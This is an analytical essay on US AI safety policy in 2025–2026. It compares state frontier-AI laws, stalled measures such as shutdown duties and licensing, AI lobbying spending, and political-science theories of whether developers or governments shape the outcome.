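# Who decides which AI safety measures are adopted: developers, governments, funders or dispersed bargaining

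## Which AI safety measures were adopted and which stalled

An AI safety measure is a rule or practice meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems, whether adopted voluntarily by a company or required by law. The concern is mostly with large-scale harms, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control. Most measures target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Laws use computing power and revenue to define exactly which developers qualify.

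Since 2023, legislators, officials, companies and advocacy groups have proposed many AI safety measures, but only some have been adopted. Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. No American statute requires a license to train or release such a model, although OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

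### From proposal to enforcement

A safety measure must pass through four stages. First, someone proposes it in a bill or policy paper. It is adopted when it becomes company policy, a signed commitment or enacted law. Developers then implement it by doing what the text requires, such as writing a report or hiring an auditor. Enforcement means checking whether developers comply and penalizing them when they don't.

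A safety measure can become law well before developers have to comply with it, as happened with third-party audits. In these audits, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety framework or the law. Advocates pushed to make them compulsory in California and New York, but neither state's law ended up requiring them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act does require them. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audit duty begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing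 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. At the end of 2026, no developer has had to undergo an audit under the act, and the attorney general cannot penalize a missed audit before 2028.

Meanwhile, on September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed, among other things, to hire an independent external auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then gave developers until December 31 to hire their auditors. If the companies meet that deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, even though the accord has no legal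 force.

### What nine sets of rules have in common

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, with analysis running to June 2026. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were signed into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 were still pending. The other three are the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments that leading AI companies signed in May 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

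Four measures recur in all nine:

- a safety framework, which the developer must write and keep up to date;
- publication of that framework, often with sensitive parts blacked out;
- risk assessment, meaning a search for dangerous capabilities in a given model;
- risk mitigation, meaning steps to prevent or limit the harm.

Several other measures appear in nearly all the texts. Security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) from theft, are in every text except Anthropic's proposal. Whistleblower protections, which shield employees who report dangers to the authorities, are missing only from the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act, though an early version of RAISE had them. Most of the texts also require developers to report serious incidents, but the deadlines vary. CSIS gives 72 hours for RAISE and 15 days for California,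 with 24 hours in both states when someone's life is in imminent danger. For Illinois the sources conflict: CSIS gives 15 days, while Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), a summary written after the signing, gives 72 hours.

The first version of RAISE required outside evaluation, but the requirement met what CSIS calls fierce opposition and was dropped from the signed text. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The Michigan bill would make outside evaluation mandatory, but it is far from passage.

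According to CSIS, the most burdensome proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This description is fair, but the nine agreeing texts are weaker evidence about causes than their number might suggest, because they are not independent. The three state laws share one template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also observes. CSIS itself suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the final SB 53 became a benchmark and the New York and Massachusetts bills shifted quickly toward it. Many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups also advised on several of the texts. California and New York may therefore have similar laws because New York copied California's political settlement.

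Measures under the same heading also differ widely in reach. SB 53's narrowest tier covers developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train. The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that amount of computation. According to public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, cited by CSIS, three models were above California's threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more were between the two thresholds. A developer can therefore have to carry out a "risk assessment" in Europe for a model that faces no requirements in California.

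Developers can also adopt a measure without carrying it out well. CSIS reports that one tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B− and other leading developers a C or worse.

### The measures that stalled

Shutdown duties are the clearest example of a measure that stalled. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model and its derivatives, and CSIS found no such duty in any of the newer state bills. The idea returned in Congress in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after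 a covered incident, and impose fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. None of the other eight texts contains this "know-your-customer" duty. An earlier version of New York's bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed too high a risk, but that clause was removed before the bill was signed.

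Liability rules written specifically for AI also stalled. After the fight over SB 1047, state bills moved away from liability and toward transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. None of the three state laws lets an injured person sue under it, and MultiState finds that only attorneys general can enforce them. Developers still face some liability. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, pointed to existing product-liability law in an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

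Licensing is harder to classify as adopted or stalled, because officials and companies put something close to it into practice without the statute that would usually come first. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before wider release, but disclaims any licensing requirement (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public access. OpenAI then held its next model, GPT-5.6, to a limited preview at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing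 in all but name. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached much the same judgment in *What Should Be Done* (2026). A legal analysis in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without some statutory authority, and the order cites none.

Congress may yet supply one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill from that package had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

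- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.
- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would displace stronger state laws. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, has been an issue throughout the debate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that paired a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state rules. AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could survive into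 a final law.

The table gives the furthest stage each measure had reached in the United States by early December 2026.

| Measure | Furthest stage | Where it stood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Implementation | Law in California, New York and Illinois; major developers already publish one | CSIS |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Implementation | Same three laws; quality varies widely between companies | CSIS |
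| Security for model weights | Adoption | Common to all the state texts | CSIS |
| Incident reporting | Adoption | Law in three states, with different deadlines; federal bills pending | CSIS, AP |
| Whistleblower protection | Adoption | Law in California and Illinois; absent from New York's final text | CSIS, Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Third-party audit | Adoption | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028; optional in California and New York; a voluntary promise in the White House accord | Skadden, CSIS, National Law Review |
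| AI-specific liability | Proposal | No right to sue under the three state laws; federal proposals pending | MultiState, Hashim and colleagues |
| Bar on releasing a dangerous model | Proposal | Gone from New York's final text; federal proposals pending | CSIS, Hashim and colleagues |
| Licensing | Proposal | No statute; informal release approvals in practice; MONITOR Act pending | Center for American Progress, Hashim and colleagues |
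| Shutdown powers | Proposal | Vetoed with SB 1047; AI Kill Switch Act in committee | CSIS, Broadband Breakfast |
| Checks on computing customers | Proposal | Only in SB 1047 among the nine texts | CSIS |

### How to infer who had influence

An actor has influence over a measure to the extent that the outcome would have been different without that actor. Researchers cannot observe that alternative outcome, so they rely on indirect evidence.

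The simplest way to learn who shaped a measure is to read what the participants say happened. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes a law that installs commonsense guardrails while spurring innovation. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee traces the bill to the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, and calls it much narrower than that earlier bill. These accounts suggest that the governor and his experts shaped the law, and they may well have. But officials have little reason to dwell on who lobbied them, advocacy groups need to impress donors, and a company that got its way may prefer to seem as if it compromised. Participants' accounts are most believable when they go against the speaker's interest, such as when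 a lobbyist admits defeat.

Preference attainment is more systematic. The researcher lists what each actor asked for, compares the list with what legislators adopted, and treats a closer match as a sign of more influence. If a company made five demands and the law meets four, it scores 80 percent. But the score depends on what the company chose to ask for. A company that asks only for what it expects to get will score 100 percent without having influenced anyone, and one that opens with extreme demands to shift the compromise in its favor can score badly even if the tactic works. Anthropic, for example, recommended disclosure duties for only the largest developers, and the state laws are very similar. It may have persuaded legislators, or it may have correctly judged what they were ready to pass. The score also depends on when the actor's position is measured. OpenAI did not get the licensing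 it supported in 2023, but that is weak evidence about its influence unless it still wanted licensing when legislators were choosing.

Measures that demand little of developers cause a different problem, because preference attainment overstates each supporter's influence on them. Suppose a disclosure rule had a 95 percent chance of passing without a company's support and 97 percent with it. The company added two percentage points, but preference attainment credits it, and every other supporter, with the whole rule. Saxena quotes Congressman Sam Liccardo naming disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as ideas that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the commitments in the White House accord do not go much beyond what the companies had already promised. Measures like these would probably have passed whoever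 was deciding, so their passage cannot be used to distinguish between the explanations. Most of the evidence comes from contested measures, in which some party did not get what it wanted.

High attainment also does not by itself establish regulatory capture, which is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Showing capture requires separate evidence of the influence and of the harm to the public.

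The remaining method is to trace changes to a bill's text and find out who made them. For SB 53, the California Legislature's official floor analysis names three groups as the bill's source (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project) and dates a major set of amendments to September 5, 2025. Combined with lobbying letters from the same weeks, this kind of record can come close to showing what caused the amendments, but often it doesn't show enough. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaces everything after the enacting clause, so readers can see exactly what changed but not who wanted the change.

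Tracing can also miss influence that leaves no edits. If the sponsors of later bills left out shutdown duties because they expected another veto, or feared that developers would move investment elsewhere, the drafts would contain no deleted clause to trace. Political scientists call the second kind of influence structural power, which a business has even without lobbying because governments depend on its investment and products.

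Five explanations could account for which measures were adopted and which stalled. If developers decide, measures pass when the largest AI companies already practice them or find them acceptable, and fail when those companies object. If governments decide, officials adopt measures that serve their own aims and can impose them over the industry's protests. If funders decide, the people who pay for research, advocacy and campaigns determine which measures are seriously considered. If a stable coalition decides, a lasting alliance of the same developers, agencies and funders shapes policy across many issues. Under pluralism, many groups compete and bargain over policy, and the winners change from one measure to the next.

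## The case that AI developers decide

On the view that developers decide, a frontier developer can shape the law without writing it, as long as it has enough influence to defeat the proposals it opposes. Legislators then end up choosing among measures that the leading companies can accept. That would explain why the most burdensome proposals in CSIS's comparison failed.

The view requires a mechanism by which a company's preferences change what officials do, as well as a pattern of the two matching. Political scientists have described several such mechanisms: lobbying, structural power, control of technical information, agenda-setting, and influence over what seems reasonable.

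For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how industry influences policy. The experts were congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in nine. They cited the status of technology executives and technical experts in seven interviews, and influence over the media in seven.

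These counts record what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before any of the three state laws existed. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. Most experts were worried about the industry's influence, but most did not think it had already captured American policy.

### Lobbying

Lobbying is the most visible of the channels. A company hires people who know legislators and their staff, often from having worked alongside them. These lobbyists get meetings easily. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, since refusing looks like a snub. The lobbyist can then object to a particular clause and suggest a replacement. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

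Federal law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending each quarter, and the latest disclosures show record amounts. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July through September, up 23 percent from the previous quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier.

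Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists amounts from the three companies' own filings that total $5.79 million, less than the $7.5 million in its title. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method, but that would make the companies harder to compare without changing the sum. POGO may have added payments that outside lobbying firms reported separately. The lower total is safer to use, and Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) gives almost the same figure, from The Verge's reading of the filings.

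Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reported that Apple also set a record.

| Company | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Gold |
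| Apple | $3.1 million | UA.News |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Infobae |

The two newest companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have quickly increased their lobbying spending from a small base. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, each a company record at the time (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

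These totals are a poor guide to influence over safety measures, partly because much of the money went to other subjects. According to UA.News, Anthropic's third-quarter filing covered children's online safety and who pays for data centers' electricity, OpenAI's covered copyright, and Nvidia's covered 6G networks. Exame notes that listing a bill in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed its provisions, and that the amount spent doesn't show whether lobbying changed anything.

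Many other organizations also lobby on AI. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, drawing on an OpenSecrets analysis, counted 774 organizations with lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025. Some oppose the developers. One of them, the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, paid registered lobbyists more in 2025 than Anthropic or Apple did, according to Bloomberg Government. But Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen showing that industry had hired 85 percent of Washington's AI lobbyists in 2023.

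Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is losing. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 set off what Axios called a scramble to negotiate. Rules on releasing new models then became one of the main subjects of the industry's lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). If lobbying and regulation grow together, that alone does not show which caused the other.

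In 2024, lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the AI industry's lobbying campaign was working, and pointed to the lack of progress on AI legislation (*The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). But lobbyists have an interest in seeming effective, and Congress often fails to pass bills even on subjects where nobody is lobbying hard.

Amba Kak's assessment is more informative because it is mixed. Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) relayed in Greek her remarks to the Financial Times. She said that federal rules were soft because of the lobbying offensive, but that the industry had resoundingly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws. Developers thus seem to have been more successful at preventing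 new federal duties than at getting Congress to act for them.

Another difficulty is that the developers want different things. Meta and OpenAI opposed state regulation, according to the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, while Anthropic wrote its own proposal for legislators. People linked to OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival political networks in the 2026 elections, Arab 48 reported in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). The companies' lobbying efforts may partly cancel each other out.

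Such splits matter because they weaken industry consensus, which one of Wei and colleagues' experts called "by far the biggest channel of influence" because governments tend to defer to it. Trade associations can create an appearance of consensus by speaking for a whole sector, and another expert said they generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. When a leading developer publicly departs from the industry position, legislators can less easily conclude that a bill is unworkable for the industry. The view that developers decide is therefore strongest for measures they all oppose. When developers disagree, anyone who holds this view also has to explain which of them will prevail.

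### Structural power

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in market economies even when it doesn't lobby. Private companies decide where to invest, whom to hire and what to build. Voters hold the government responsible for growth and jobs, but officials can't order companies to supply them, so they have to offer inducements. An official who thinks a new rule would drive investment away may soften or abandon it, even if no company has made a threat or knows that the rule was being considered.

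Governments have several reasons to depend on the AI industry. Joseph Hoefer, chief AI officer at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, compared AI in the PYMNTS article to semiconductors, telecoms infrastructure and defense procurement. A government that buys a developer's models, wants data centers built at home and worries about falling behind China has a lot to lose if the developer slows down. Kak told the Financial Times that the companies had lobbied as much to win a supportive industrial policy as to deter regulation. If they get that policy, governments will have a larger stake in protecting the companies' success.

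Interviews and lobbying records are badly suited to detecting this kind of power. Wei and colleagues' list of mechanisms has no separate entry for it, and they note that no interviewee discussed companies' investments in legislators' districts. Better evidence would be an official's memo or testimony showing that fear of lost investment had weakened a bill before any company complained.

Structural power also has limits. A company gains little leverage by threatening to relocate if the law applies to every developer that offers its models in the state, wherever it is headquartered. Officials also have less reason to court a company's investment if voters don't want it. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune, about a third of Americans said data centers do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. An official whose district is fighting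 a data center might gain votes by driving it away.

The export controls on Anthropic show a further limit to developers' structural power. The government depended on AI companies in June 2026, yet it took a leading developer's models off the market. Officials lose much less by acting against one company, whose competitors remain available, than they would by stopping all the leading developers at once. Structural power should therefore protect the industry from strict general rules better than it protects any one company from an order. Federal policy in 2026 fits this fairly well. Gregory Allen, founder of the policy analysis firm Decision Tree Research, told the Financial Times that even written policy resembled letters to one company more than rules applied consistently to everyone.

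### Control of technical information

Officials who want to regulate a model need to know what it can do, how the company tests it and what a proposed safeguard would cost. The developer usually knows these things first, and is sometimes the only one who does. It can publish results that make regulation look unnecessary, withhold others, or answer questions slowly. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study cited OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models.

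Lobbyists can also teach lawmakers about AI. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told ABC News in 2024 that educating members of Congress was the main thing his group did. Lawmakers relied on lobbyists for this because universities and nonprofits struggled to keep up with the technology. Even if everything the lobbyists taught was true, congressional staffers would be learning the subject partly from companies with a stake in the outcome.

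Companies can gain an advantage when a policy debate turns on technical detail. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Outside researchers could challenge the companies' arguments, but many depend on companies for funding or for the computing power needed to study large models. A company can also raise the profile of views it agrees with by funding academics who already hold them. Wei and colleagues do not claim that dependence on companies makes the research dishonest.

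*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this argument. Federal agencies often have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and a well-resourced industry might try to overwhelm them with technical material. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations and requests for information from 10 agencies, excluding very short submissions and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking its output against hand-annotated comments.

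Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organizations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses, by about 38 percent.

The result counts against the idea that companies win by submitting large amounts of evidence to the public record. It counts less against the rest of the information argument, because a developer's advantage may lie in unpublished knowledge, which wouldn't appear as a citation, or in private briefings that never enter the record. The businesses in the sample also included every kind of company that commented on AI rules, and only a few were frontier developers. Trade associations, which usually represent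 companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so some of the industry's evidence comes through them.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments affected any rule, because many of the 40 proceedings had not yet produced a rule. The earlier research they review on federal rulemaking is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her coauthors found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

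### Setting the agenda

The outcomes of open disputes show only part of a company's influence. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that a group also exercises power when it keeps an issue from coming up for decision. If a legislature never votes on licensing, researchers who count votes will find no defeat for licensing and conclude that there was no conflict.

AI companies can set the policy agenda by writing the first version of the rules themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and leading developers agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the White House the same year. Legislators who wanted to regulate could then make an existing practice compulsory, which was easier than designing something new, and debate could turn to details such as who must publish a safety framework and how often. A licensing requirement looks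 extreme next to such a bill, so a sponsor who wants to pass something may never propose one.

A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that these voluntary announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer said companies also have a commercial motive, because a company that gets its own practices written into law pays little to comply, while competitors who do less must catch up. Companies also pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. Such rules would shift much of the burden from the developer to the customers who deploy its models.

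Major developers had published safety frameworks before any state required them, which fits this account closely. But legislators had their own reasons to choose this measure. They could see that it was feasible, and a requirement that companies already meet is less likely to have unexpected costs. Wei and colleagues themselves caution that self-regulation can be beneficial and that agenda-setting isn't always harmful. Showing that developers set the agenda would require a case where legislators seriously considered a stricter measure but dropped it before any vote because of the companies.

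The 2026 agenda was also wider than the developers' own, since it included the MONITOR Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. If the companies had once kept licensing and shutdown powers off the agenda, they no longer could. The two bills are weaker evidence of this than they may seem, because introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. Leadership can still leave it in committee without a vote, which comes close to what Bachrach and Baratz described.

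### Shaping what seems reasonable

Steven Lukes took the argument further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He proposed that the most effective use of power is to shape what people want so that they never develop a grievance. Applied to AI, the claim would be that officials sincerely reject strict measures because they have come to believe that regulation stifles innovation or that any delay hands the lead to China.

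The experts in Wei and colleagues' study described how companies spread such beliefs. Lobbyists present safety and innovation as opposites. Executives dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand how the systems work, and promote the judgment of the engineers who build them. The experts also said that some officials want to be close to famous technology executives and come to share their views. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told ABC News in 2024 that lobbyists constantly said not to do what the European Union had done, and that he hadn't heard anyone defend the EU.

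Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure how common these tactics are. They drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were narratives that portray regulation as unnecessary or excessive, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing law.

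A count like this can show that a tactic exists, that it recurs in several countries and that journalists encounter some tactics more often than others, but not that the tactics worked. A company's argument counts as an instance even if the article reports that officials rejected it. The ranking also partly reflects what reporters can see, since private lobbying gets less news coverage than public speeches, and the articles come from moments when companies were especially active. To estimate effects, researchers would need to test whether measures that faced heavy use of a tactic fared worse than similar measures that didn't. The AI Act became law despite the narratives that surrounded its negotiation, although they may have weakened it.

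Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, meaning that it looks for recurring ideas in the transcripts. Tran and colleagues cite it as evidence that industry has a large advantage over other groups in congressional testimony. Transcripts suit Lukes's argument better than news articles do, because they capture senators' assumptions as well as witnesses'. But they can't show where a senator's assumptions came from. A senator might worry about China because a company raised it, or because of military briefings that have nothing to do with AI companies.

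Lukes's approach is generally hard to test. If officials agree with the industry, a researcher can always say that the industry shaped their beliefs, so only disagreement could count as evidence against the theory. Many members of the public now disagree with the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, told POGO that AI companies were spending record sums because Americans were demanding accountability and regulation. If he is right, the companies had to pay for influence in Washington because they had failed to persuade voters.

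### Strict rules to block rivals, or weak rules for everyone

Even if developers decide, it isn't obvious what they would choose. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that established companies often want regulation. A licensing system, for instance, can keep out new competitors who can't afford to comply, which raises prices for customers. Many critics saw OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 as an attempt to do this. Later theorists, including the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, extended the idea of regulatory capture to industries that use their influence to get weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules.

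Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared weak regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this theory fitted the AI industry. One said developers had not yet built profitable businesses worth protecting. The other pointed out that training a frontier model could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps almost everyone out of the market.

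The state laws don't look like Stigler's model either. California's revenue threshold puts the heaviest duties on the incumbents and spares their smaller rivals, and no state enacted licensing, which would have helped the incumbents most in Stigler's account. The former staffer's point about codifying existing practice supports a milder version of his argument, but that version concerns competition among companies that are already large.

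Together, the two models can explain almost any outcome. A strict law can be attributed to incumbents who wanted to exclude their rivals, and a weak law to an industry that wanted to be left alone. Researchers can test the view that developers decide only if they establish what each company wanted before the outcome was known.

Opponents of regulation also use the accusation of capture as a political tactic. Wei and colleagues cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among those whose accusations seemed self-serving. A company that releases its models openly, or an investor in start-ups, can oppose licensing by saying it would entrench OpenAI and Google. The argument might be correct, but it also lets opponents of regulation treat a large developer's support for any safety measure as evidence against that measure.

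Showing regulatory capture also requires some agreement on what serves the public, and that agreement is hard to find. The experts in the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation and legal certainty.

### What the view predicts

The view makes four predictions that the record can test:

- Measures that the leading developers jointly oppose will fail, or will pass only after legislators remove what the companies objected to. A binding measure that becomes law over their united opposition, with the contested duty intact, would count heavily against the view.
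- When a law does pass, its duties will stay close to what the leading companies were already doing. The view would lose support if a law forced most of them to change their practices at significant cost.
- When developers disagree, the outcome will follow what the least willing of them can accept, since each has enough influence to block a measure. A law that passed with one developer's support over the determined opposition of several others would contradict this. It would suggest that legislators had a choice of allies, and with it some power of their own.
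- Enforcement will be weakest where it would cost developers most, and companies will remain free to loosen their own policies. Large penalties or forced withdrawals that apply across the industry would be evidence against this.

The first prediction is the most important because the veto is central to the claim. Two episodes from 2026 provide some evidence against the view, though neither is a clear test. Export controls placed a heavy burden on Anthropic, but they targeted one company and did not create a general rule. The companies that wanted Congress to override state laws did not succeed, but Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on how to regulate AI, and failing to obtain a new law does not show that developers are unable to block one.

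## The case that governments decide

The view that governments decide rests on their legal authority and on officials' motives. Lobbyists can draft a clause and companies can threaten to invest elsewhere, but only officials can sign a law, refuse an export license or prosecute a violation. On this view, officials also have aims of their own, such as national security, re-election or a larger role for their agency, and those aims explain which AI safety measures become binding.

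The case that governments decide depends mostly on the claim about officials' motives. If officials only ever signed what the strongest lobby put in front of them, they would still have authority, but the lobby would decide which safety measures were adopted.

### Officials with aims of their own

The political scientist Eric Nordlinger set out the argument in *On the Autonomy of the Democratic State* (1981). He defined a state as autonomous to the extent that officials turn their own preferences into policy. Sometimes they do this against the wishes of the most powerful private groups, and sometimes they persuade those groups first. Often the two sides want the same thing from the start. Nordlinger pointed out that officials may then be doing what they would have done anyway, although observers tend to assume that private groups are in charge.

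The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued in her essay *Bringing the State Back In* (1985) that a state needs capacity, including money, trained staff and information, to carry out its aims. A government that can't test an AI model has to rely on the developer's claims about it.

Capacity can also make an agency independent of elected politicians. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) traced how parts of the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture achieved this in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their officials built reputations for doing things nobody else could do and won supporters in many groups. Politicians then deferred to them even when they preferred another policy, because overruling a trusted agency was politically risky.

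### How a veto changes a bill

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) shifted attention from officials' aims to their positions. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes all of them will accept.

The threat of a veto can change a bill without any lobbying. Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 0 because there is no law yet. Most legislators want an 8. The governor wants a 3 and prefers whichever option is closer to that. The governor would veto an 8 because it is five points from 3, while having no law is only three points away. The governor would sign any bill below 6, so legislators who know this will pass one just under 6 and drop the duties that would have made it an 8.

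Any company that had asked for a weaker bill would then count as influential under preference attainment, even if the governor never heard from it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a narrower bill, which fits this pattern.

The same arithmetic implies that developers could weaken a future law by voluntarily adopting better practices now, at least if the governor doesn't care whether good practice is compulsory. If developers already follow practices worth 2 points, the status quo is only one point from the governor's ideal of 3, and the governor will sign nothing stricter than 4.

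However, the example assumes that the governor prefers 3 without explaining why. If the governor chose 3 out of fear that developers would leave the state, the veto is still real, but developers' structural power explains its use. Evidence for state autonomy has to show where officials' preferences came from as well as who had the authority to decide.

### The federal testing agreements

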